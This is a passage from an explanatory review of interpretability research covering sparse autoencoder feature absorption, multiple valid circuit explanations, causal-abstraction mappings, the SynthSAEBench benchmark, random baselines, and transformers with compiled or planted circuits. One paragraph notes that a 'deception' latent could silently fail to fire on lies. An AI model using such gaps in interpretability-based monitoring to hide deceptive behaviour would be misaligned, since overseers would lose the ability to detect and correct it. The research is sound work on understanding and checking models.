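The true dictionary is e₁ and e₂. An alternative keeps e₁ but replaces e₂ with (e₁ + e₂)/√2, the direction halfway between the two, which also has length one. Both reconstruct the two activations exactly:

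| Input | Activation | Latents with the true dictionary | Total | Latents with the alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | animal 1, dog 0 | 1 | animal 1, dog 0 | 1 |
| Dog | (1, 1) | animal 1, dog 1 | 2 | animal 0, dog 1.41 | 1.41 |

The classic SAE penalizes the total, so its training favors the alternative, in which the "animal" latent does not activate on dogs. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the "dog" latent has absorbed the "animal" direction. A one-step encoder can easily produce it by computing the "animal" latent as the first number minus the second, which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog.

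No dictionary with columns of length one does better than the alternative, because the latents' values must add up to at least the length of the activation, and the alternative reaches this minimum for both inputs. Adding a third latent therefore doesn't help. More data doesn't help either, because the alternative fits every further cat and dog equally well. Overlap between features doesn't cause the problem, since the two true directions are at right angles.

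The result depends somewhat on the strength of the dog feature. At half strength, the true code totals 1.5 and the alternative totals 1.21, but the alternative sets the "animal" latent to half its proper value. At double strength, the alternative would need an "animal" value of −1, and latents cannot be negative, so data with many strong dog features would favour the true dictionary. Replacing the penalty with a TopK rule doesn't solve the problem. If k = 1, only the alternative can represent a dog exactly. If k = 2, both dictionaries fit and the loss does not favour the true one.

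Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four artificial features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four latents learned one for each. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, still at an overall rate of 5%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 learned a mixture of both directions. The other two latents stayed correct.

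They also found a case in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that particular word fires instead. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. The "short" latent had therefore been carrying the information about the first letter.

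A "deception" latent could have the same kind of gap. If a dictionary also contains a latent for telling lies, the deception latent may not fire on lies, yet someone reading its strongest examples would find nothing wrong with the label. Comparing training runs might not reveal the gap. In the alternative dictionary, "animal" and "dog" never fire together, so its codes meet the variety requirement that the true codes fail, and every run could learn this same wrong dictionary.

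### Many circuits in one small network

Researchers who look for circuits face a similar problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit.

They first removed parts of the network and kept all 85 remaining subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each one, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. A single neuron can allow several interpretations. For example, if a neuron has the value 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1, it computes OR with a cut-off between 0 and 1, and AND with a cut-off between 1 and 2. The 85 subnetworks had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total,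 an average of 535.8 each.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps. They accepted a match only if every interchange intervention produced the output that the algorithm predicted. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. The network has only 18 connections, so the 85 circuits must overlap heavily. XOR is also an unusually simple task, with only four combinations of inputs, although Méloux and colleagues added noise to them. The number of explanations fell significantly when they trained networks to compute more gates at once, up to four. Language models do far more than that, so there is some reason to hope that fewer explanations would fit them.

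However, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Any of the 45,543 interpretations is enough to predict the network's output, but removing one step of the computation requires knowing which neurons carry it out.

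### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. Many researchers instead allow a step to lie along a direction, and look for it by training a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. This practice is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. The theory doesn't require the map to be linear. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it.

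For example, suppose the first section's network for adding three numbers starts by adding the first two, but a researcher claims that a middle layer holds the sum of the last two. She runs the network on 2, 3, 4 and on 6, 1, 5. If she is right, copying the supposed sum from the second run (1 + 5 = 6) into the first should give 2 + 6 = 8.

Her map turns each activation into a new list of variables. She swaps one variable, and the map's inverse turns the list back into an activation. If the layer still holds enough information to recover all three inputs, the map itself can calculate 3 + 4, store the result in one variable and keep everything else in the others. After the swap, the inverse only has to return some activation from which the network outputs 8, so the test succeeds even though the map did the addition.

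The proof shows that this can work for every swap at once. It assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can, and that the network gives the right answers.

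In experiments, Sutter and colleagues did not need the last assumption. They tested Pythia language models on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm identifies the giver and returns the other person's name. With a flexible map, interchange interventions gave the predicted result 100% of the time in untrained models with random weights. The map also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task.

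The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. In a different task, deciding whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, their most flexible maps never got above about 50% for one of three algorithms, possibly because the maps were still too small.

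### Narrowing the answers

An obvious response is to restrict the map, for example to a rotation of the activations, which can't look up answers for each input separately. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while a linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task. They take this as intuitive support for linear maps, but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map may have learned some of the task too. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have independent reasons to think the features are linear.

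Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to whole neurons, with no rotation allowed, and still found more than one explanation. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't single one out either. They suggest a stricter rule that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. Testing maps on new names, as Sutter and colleagues did, can also rule out bad ones.

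More informative data can also help. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers those concepts up to order and scale. In the animal example, changing "a cat" to "a dog" changes the activation by (0, 1), which is the "dog" direction by itself. Describing this change takes one direction in the true dictionary and two in the alternative, so sparsity favours the true dictionary if such pairs are common enough. But if every pair replaced a rock with a dog, "animal" and "dog" would always change together and the method couldn't separate them. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic.

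A researcher could also intervene on the model directly by removing the "animal" direction from a dog's activation, leaving (0, 1), and checking whether the model still treats the dog as an animal. If it doesn't, that suggests later layers use "animal" separately, as the true dictionary implies. However, no ordinary input produces the activation (0, 1), so it never occurred in training. A strange answer could mean that the intervention removed "animal", or only that the model had no learned response to such an activation.

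## Synthetic activations built from known features

The uniqueness theorems depend on conditions that nobody can check in a language model. Researchers who generate synthetic activations can choose those conditions, train an ordinary SAE and compare its dictionary with the features they used to build the activations.

In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, built a toy data set of activations from known features. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they reported that a one-layer autoencoder with a sparsity penalty could recover those features. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge scored dictionaries by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which is the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest dictionary column, averaged over the true features. Other researchers reproduced the toy result, but the method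 at first worked poorly on real models, according to *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Nearly all later work on sparse autoencoder designs included some synthetic data, but each paper made its own, sometimes with fewer than ten features, so nobody could compare results across papers.

### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, replaces these one-off data sets with a large standard one. Its features are 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, adjusted slightly to reduce overlap. The cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour still averages about 0.15. This overlap shrinks as a layer gets wider and grows very slowly with the number of features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

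Each feature also has a firing rate. The rates follow a Zipf-like curve, as word frequencies do in a language, so a few features are common and most are rare. The most common feature fires in 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%.

To decide which features fire in one activation, the generator draws a number from a bell curve for every feature and compares it with a threshold:

g ~ N(0, Σ), and feature i fires if gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

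Here pᵢ is the feature's rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts it into the threshold that a standard normal variable exceeds at that rate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64. Σ makes the numbers for different features depend on 25 shared random influences, so some pairs of features fire together more often than they would if the numbers were independent, and others less often. The effect is weak. With the standard settings, the correlation between two features' numbers is typically only about 0.05, positive or negative.

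The hierarchy creates much stronger dependence. It contains 10,880 of the features, in 128 trees that each have one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The generator switches a child off whenever its parent is off, and if several siblings would fire at once, it keeps one at random. These rules would make the children fire too rarely, so the generator raises their initial rates to compensate. For example, if "animal" should fire 10% of the time and its child "dog" 2%, "dog" has to fire in at least 20% of the initial draws, because only a tenth of those will coincide with "animal".

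Each feature that fires gets a strength, usually around 4 or 5, and a child feature's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The generator also adds a small constant vector to every activation. Activations contain about 34 active features on average.

An SAE trains on 200 million such activations without access to the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary of 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they believe SAEs for language models also have too few latents to represent every feature. An ideal dictionary of that size would presumably cover the 4,096 most common features, of which about 25 are active at a time.

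### Directions and firings

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the dictionary has the right directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over the pairs:

MCC = (1/n) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

where wⱼ is a latent's direction, dᵢ is the direction of the feature paired with it, and n is the number of pairs. Since n is 4,096 in the standard test, an SAE can score 1 without covering all 16,384 features. Uniqueness drops the one-to-one rule. It takes the best match for each latent and divides the number of different features among those matches by the number of latents.

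The two scores can give quite different impressions. Suppose that two latents have these similarities to two features:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Latent 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing latent 1 with A and latent 2 with B gives an average of 0.5. Pairing latent 1 with B and latent 2 with A gives (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55, so the MCC is 0.55, the higher of the two. But both latents match A best, so uniqueness is 0.5, and the dictionary has found A twice and missed B. MMCS, the older score, would be 0.6 because it uses latent 1 for both features.

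F1 measures whether a latent fires at the right times. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which its best-matching feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 activations, and its latent fires on 50 of those 100 and nowhere else. The latent is right 99.5% of the time, but a latent that never fired would be right 99%. F1 is more informative. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67.

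A latent with the correct direction may still not fire correctly. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined latents that had a cosine of at least 0.9 with a known feature. In a degraded SAE, up to 77% of them never fired when the feature was present, and in a well-trained SAE 9% never did. For this reason, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) scores the recovery of directions and firings separately. It also removes the parent feature's direction before scoring a child feature, so that a latent gets no credit for "dog" just because it points towards "animal".

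Cosines are also harder to interpret when the true directions are similar to each other. In one test in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), 16 directions share a large common component. A single column along that component would have a cosine of roughly 0.84 with all 16 directions without identifying any of them. SynthSAEBench mostly avoids this problem because its directions overlap very little.

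### Good features and good reconstructions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five SAE designs. The standard design is the classic SAE from the first section, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero. BatchTopK resembles TopK but fixes the number of active latents only on average across a batch of activations. The remaining two, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit, need more explanation. These are the scores when an average of 25 latents are active:

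| Design | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 77.9% |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 79.2% |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 79.5% |
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 76.5% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 83.5% |

Among these designs, Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction but the worst F1. The design with the best F1 ranks fourth in reconstruction.

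None of the SAEs comes close to a perfect score. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the correct labels to train a simple classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features. These probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. A linear readout of the activations is therefore enough to detect when nearly all of these features fire, but the SAEs don't learn to do so without labels.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, reconstructs each activation four times, using its first 128 latents, its first 512, its first 2,048 and all 4,096. Training minimizes the sum of the four errors, which discourages absorption. In the last section's example, the cat is (1, 0) and the dog is (1, 1). If the smallest group has room for an "animal" latent but not a "dog" latent, its squared error on the dog is 1 when the "animal" latent fires and 2 when it doesn't, as happens under absorption.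 An ordinary SAE avoids this extra error because its "dog" latent is always available to help reconstruct the dog.

However, a group with a single latent can do better still if the latent's direction is slightly closer to "dog". The best single direction is 32 degrees away from "animal" if half of all animals are dogs, and about 6 degrees away if one in ten is. This kind of mixing, called hedging, can affect any dictionary with fewer latents than features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want future designs to overcome it.

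Matryoshka SAEs probably reconstruct slightly worse than BatchTopK for two reasons. Their training minimizes four errors, and the full dictionary's error is only one of them. Avoiding absorption also uses more latents. Representing a dog takes two, while an absorbing SAE needs only one and can use the spare latent to reduce some other error. But a spare latent may also fire when its feature is absent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cut the average number of active latents from 25 to 20, BatchTopK's F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.82, while its MCC hardly changed. They attribute such improvements in F1 to absorption. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, similarly found that allowing more active latents keeps MCC high long after F1 has started to fall, so the best setting depends on whether the goal is to recover features' directions or to detect when they fire.

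### How Matching Pursuit fits noise

A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, whereas the other designs compute them all in one step. It finds the column that best matches the activation, subtracts the activation's component along that column, and repeats on the remainder. This lets it correct for overlap between columns as it goes, which a one-step encoder cannot do. In principle, this could help it find the true features.

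Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance, even though its MCC and F1 fell, while the other four designs explained less. They conclude that Matching Pursuit improves its reconstructions by fitting the noise that overlapping features create.

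Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. After several picks, the remainder is mostly a mix of small contributions from many features. Among 4,096 columns, at least one will align weakly with almost any such mix, and the alignment is closer in fewer dimensions. If the columns were random, a single pick would remove about 5% of the remainder's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. Picking the best-aligned column reduces the error whether or not its feature is active.

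### A harder test with simpler data

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used data with no hierarchy or correlations among its features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, each independently of the rest. They also matched the SAEs' settings to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

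When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. Korznikov and colleagues then varied the firing rates from about three in a million to 6%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common.

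These data are more crowded than SynthSAEBench. When a feature is off, the active features still produce a false reading along its direction. If all active features are equally strong, the false reading is typically about 0.45 times as large as a real one, compared with about 0.2 in SynthSAEBench. The crowding can't explain the first result by itself, because TopK found nearly all the features in the same data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

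Shi and colleagues compare the two studies and point out that the recovery percentages also depend on the matching rule. If every latent had a cosine similarity of 0.79 with its own feature, the MCC would be 0.79, about the best in the table above, but at a cut-off of 0.8 none of the features would count as recovered.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench. With 20 active latents, TopK had an MMCS of 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. The Matryoshka design, which had the highest F1 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, therefore came last on activations from the same generator. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because MMCS averages over true features while MCC averages over matched pairs, and Korznikov and colleagues kept the training settings they had used on their own data. But anyone claiming that one design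 recovers features best needs to specify the data, the training settings and the score.

### Random baselines on real models

Korznikov and colleagues then used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, to check whether the usual tests could at least distinguish a trained SAE from one with important parts fixed at random. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE is trained. In another, the encoder's directions stay random. In a third, called soft-frozen, the decoder's directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

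The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent detects a concept such as a profession or a language, where 0.5 is chance. The editing score comes from a test that changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
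|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had one language model describe each latent and a second use that description to predict which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one.

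Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they say their baselines match trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each test, but no single baseline does well on all of them. With three runs of each SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The gaps in probing and editing are often small, though, and it is troubling that random directions get so close.

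The soft-frozen baseline is also not fully random, because a column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any column can point straight at a given feature. However, a column could still have a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, which is about the average match that standard SAEs achieve on SynthSAEBench. Their best answer to this concern is a stricter version with a minimum cosine of 0.95, which limits the learned component to 0.31 and still scored 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing.

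On Llama, the editing test can barely distinguish a working SAE from a broken one. Its score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One baseline explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but scored 0.485 for editing. The corresponding trained SAE scored 0.527.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) had already reported a similar result, but with the language model randomized instead of the SAE. Measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for trained and untrained models. Korznikov and colleagues present their own results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap between the design and the baselines on each test.

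### Is it a minimum test?

Both synthetic data sets assume that activations are sums of fixed directions, so an SAE could score perfectly on them and still misdescribe a structure such as the circular arrangement of weekdays. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this limitation and describe SynthSAEBench as only a minimum test.

This is a good reply on linearity, but it assumes that a language model is at least as hard as the synthetic data in other ways, which may be false. For example, SynthSAEBench places its directions almost at random, whereas a trained network might give perpendicular directions to features that often fire together, which would make them easier to separate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how many features a language model has, or how correlated and hierarchical they are. Settings like these can change which SAE design scores best. The standard SAE had the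 lowest MCC in the main comparison, but the highest when they made each feature's strength vary much more between activations.

They argue that the benchmark is realistic enough because it reproduces what researchers have seen on language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on it despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit shows the opposite pattern, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are nearly equivalent, and supervised probes beat them all. This supports their argument, but less strongly than a successful prediction would, since they already knew about these patterns. By contrast, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK was far ahead on their synthetic data, but on Gemma its random baselines came about as close to the trained version as those of other designs did. They concluded that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the simplified setup.

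Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs and how people train them, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that SAEs have trouble even when the hypothesis is true, but not that it is true of language models. In language models, SAEs may have this trouble and the hypothesis may also be false.

Synthetic data are more convincing when they test a specific explanation that researchers can then check on real models. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) investigated why the same SAE had almost no dead latents (latents that never fire) on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. They suspected that some entries of AlphaFold3's activations are large and nearly constant, so latents pointing away from the average activation can never fire. To test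 this, they made synthetic activations and varied the length of the average relative to the variation around it. The share of latents that were dead at the start of training rose with this ratio, closely following a formula they had derived. The ratio also predicted the ranking of death rates well across 454 combinations of real models and layers. Subtracting the average from AlphaFold3's activations cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

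SynthSAEBench would probably not have revealed this problem, because it adds a constant vector of length 0.5 to activations with an average length of 28. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn about such "unknown unknowns", which nobody can put into synthetic data before noticing them in a real network.

SynthSAEBench cannot test feature labels under any settings, because its synthetic features have no meaning. An SAE can find the direction of feature 1,347 and fire at exactly the right times, but there is no concept for a label to describe. When Chanin used SynthSAEBench as ground truth to audit other SAE benchmarks, he therefore had to leave out the one that scores written descriptions of latents.

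## Transformers with planted circuits

Researchers can choose an algorithm and build a network that runs it. The network's features then have a meaning and a role in the computation, both of which synthetic features lack.

### Testing methods on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is a precedent from neuroscience. It applied the field's standard methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its adders down to its 3,510 transistors, and a simulator gives the state of every transistor while the chip runs a video game.

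They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and the pattern would probably not carry over to other games.

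Correlations were misleading too. The activity of five transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none of them is directly involved in setting that brightness. A search for patterns across all the transistors found real signals, including the chip's clock, but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

Claims about features often rest on the same two kinds of evidence: when a latent fires and what changes when researchers switch it off. Jonas and Kording could tell that such evidence was misleading only because they already knew how the chip worked. They recommend trying methods on well-understood systems first. They also think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one simple operation instead of running a whole game. Researchers can set up a transformer to repeat one simple operation in this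 way.

### Compiling a program into weights

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions by taking weighted averages, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons, processes each position separately. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a programming language whose operations correspond to these parts. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

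One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input x a c x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

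In the compiled transformer, the MLP in the first layer computes the marks and an attention head in the second layer averages them. The residual stream has 14 entries, each with a fixed meaning: six for the possible tokens, five for the positions, one for the mark, one for the fraction and one for a constant. The mark is a feature under most of the competing definitions, because it is a nameable property, a direction and a variable in the algorithm.

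Researchers can also use the program to predict what interventions will do. Suppose a researcher runs the network on `a x a a` and copies the mark at the second position into the run on `x a c x`. The marks become 1, 1, 0, 1, so the last output should be 3/4. Without this change, the two runs end in 1/4 and 1/2.

However, compiled transformers are poor stand-ins for trained ones. They consist largely of zeros, they have no superposition, and the program leaves much of the activation space unused. A method for finding circuits could do well by ignoring everything that is zero. Tracr also compresses the residual stream to make the models more realistic, but components that were all zeros stay that way. Tracr describes it as unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

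### Training a network to follow a program

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to give a trained network a chosen causal structure. Researchers decide in advance which component will hold which program variable, then train the network to respond to interchange interventions as the program does. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, a different group from the Gupta and colleagues who studied weekdays, added a stricter requirement and called the result Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT). It uses three losses. If N is the network, P is the compiled program, b and s are two inputs and y is the correct answer for b, the losses compare these outputs:

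behaviour loss: N on b, with y

alignment loss: N on b with an assigned component copied from s, with P on b with the matching variable copied from s

strictness loss: N on b with a spare component copied from s, with y

The behaviour loss is the usual training signal and rewards correct answers. To illustrate the alignment loss, suppose a program subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening brackets. A first run on ( ( ( ) returns 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and a second run on ( ) ) ) returns 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. If the fraction of opening brackets in the first run is replaced with the one from the second, the program returns 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The network must also return 0 when the same swap is made in the component assigned to that fraction, so that component has to carry the fraction of opening brackets.

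These two losses can still leave part of the computation in components that have no assigned role. Suppose a network with three components should compute 3x + 2. The first component computes exactly that, the second adds x and the third subtracts x. For x = 1 the output is 5, which is correct. Copying the first component's output from a run on x = 4 gives 14, which matches the program, so the alignment loss is zero. But copying the second component's output from that run gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the answer should still be 5. The strictness loss penalizes this error. A component with no assigned role can still add a constant without penalty, because copying a constant from one run to another changes nothing.

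### How reliable is the answer key?

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers, 85 of them trained with SIIT to follow RASP programs. The last one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small for completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to". The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, compared with the one or two that Tracr usually produces, so they can have heads they don't need.

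Gupta and colleagues ran most of their tests on 16 of the models. In the model planted with the "fraction of x" program, copying either of the two circuit components from another run changed the output every time, while copying a spare one changed it in at most 9% of runs. In the other 15 models, copying a spare component changed the output in at most 4% of runs. In models trained without the strictness loss, spare components often had large effects.

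Gupta and colleagues also ran a harsher test, which gave worse results. They replaced all the spare components at once with their average values, which should have little effect if only the planted circuit computes the output. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Errors were large in the "fraction of x" model, which outputs a quantity between 0 and 1. None of its outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 29% stayed within 0.1.

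They point out that replacing so many components at once can put a network into states it never encountered in training, and they expect ordinary networks to have the same problem. Another possible explanation is that the strictness loss originally tested one spare component at a time, so two spare components could have learned to compensate for each other. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, suspected this and changed the training so that every step copies each spare component with a probability of 50%. The 69 models later added to InterpBench use this version.

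Setting a single spare component to zero also changed the output in many of the 16 models. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers widely regard this test as unreliable, but they concede that their circuits may not be entirely true. The answer key is therefore most trustworthy for the kind of intervention used in training.

They also checked whether planted networks resemble ordinary ones, small transformers trained only to give the right answers on the same tasks. For the "fraction of x" program, they compared the distributions of weights in one MLP matrix. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 between the compiled and ordinary networks but only 0.16 between the planted and ordinary ones. In another test, they used a circuit-finding method to remove more and more of each network and recorded how accuracy fell. Averaged over five tasks, the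 correlation with ordinary networks was 0.80 for planted networks and 0.57 for compiled ones. Planted networks were more realistic than compiled ones in both tests, but neither test included a language model.

### Ranking methods for finding circuits

Five methods competed to find the planted circuits:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time, and leaves it out if the output hardly changes.
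- Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep.
- Edgewise SP does the same for connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once.
- EAP with integrated gradients combines gradients from several points for a better estimate.

Gupta and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a true connection above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods on the 16 models. The last column gives the chance that ACDC's score on one randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on another randomly chosen model, with ties counting as half.

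| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| Edgewise SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |

ACDC is clearly better than EAP and SP on these models, but the rest of the ranking is less certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC beats edgewise SP and is as good as EAP with integrated gradients, because only the first difference is statistically significant. However, the second difference is slightly larger by the measure in the last column, and failing to detect a difference with 16 models does not show that two methods are equally good. The evidence for the first difference is also fairly weak, because its p-value is 0.028 and Gupta and colleagues made ten pairwise comparisons.

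An earlier study found no significant difference between ACDC and SP, but it relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which are a poor ground truth. In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the published circuit for "Kristi gave it to" mattered more than some inside it. The published circuit also omits the first layer's MLP, although copying that MLP's output from another run changed the model's output in 99.9% of cases.

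Planted circuits can test descriptions of what a component does as well as claims about where it is, because each component has a purpose in the program. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) traces 163 components in 84 InterpBench models to the program variables they implement and records the role of each. The five categories of role are "indicator", "aggregator", "mapper", "combiner" and "router". In the "fraction of x" model, the MLP is an indicator and the attention head is an aggregator.

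They then had AI agents run experiments on the circuits to work out what the components did. The best agent chose the right category for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always answering "mapper". Describing components in words was harder. Two language models graded each description from 0 to 1, and Khan and colleagues used the lower grade. The best agent averaged 0.59. The stronger agents usually started with sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code crashed.

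### Several circuits in one MLP

Each InterpBench model runs one small program, so it has too few features to need superposition. Gupta and colleagues did not try SAEs on these models. The circuits are also planted only at the level of whole components, so the answer key for the "fraction of x" model identifies the MLP that computes the marks but not the direction that carries them.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to create polysemantic neurons by planting several programs in one network and routing them through the same MLPs. They used four tasks: deciding whether brackets are balanced, deciding whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing repeated neighbouring letters, and removing letters that have already appeared. Every input starts with a number that identifies the task, and a separate attention head reads it. The programs don't share any other attention heads.

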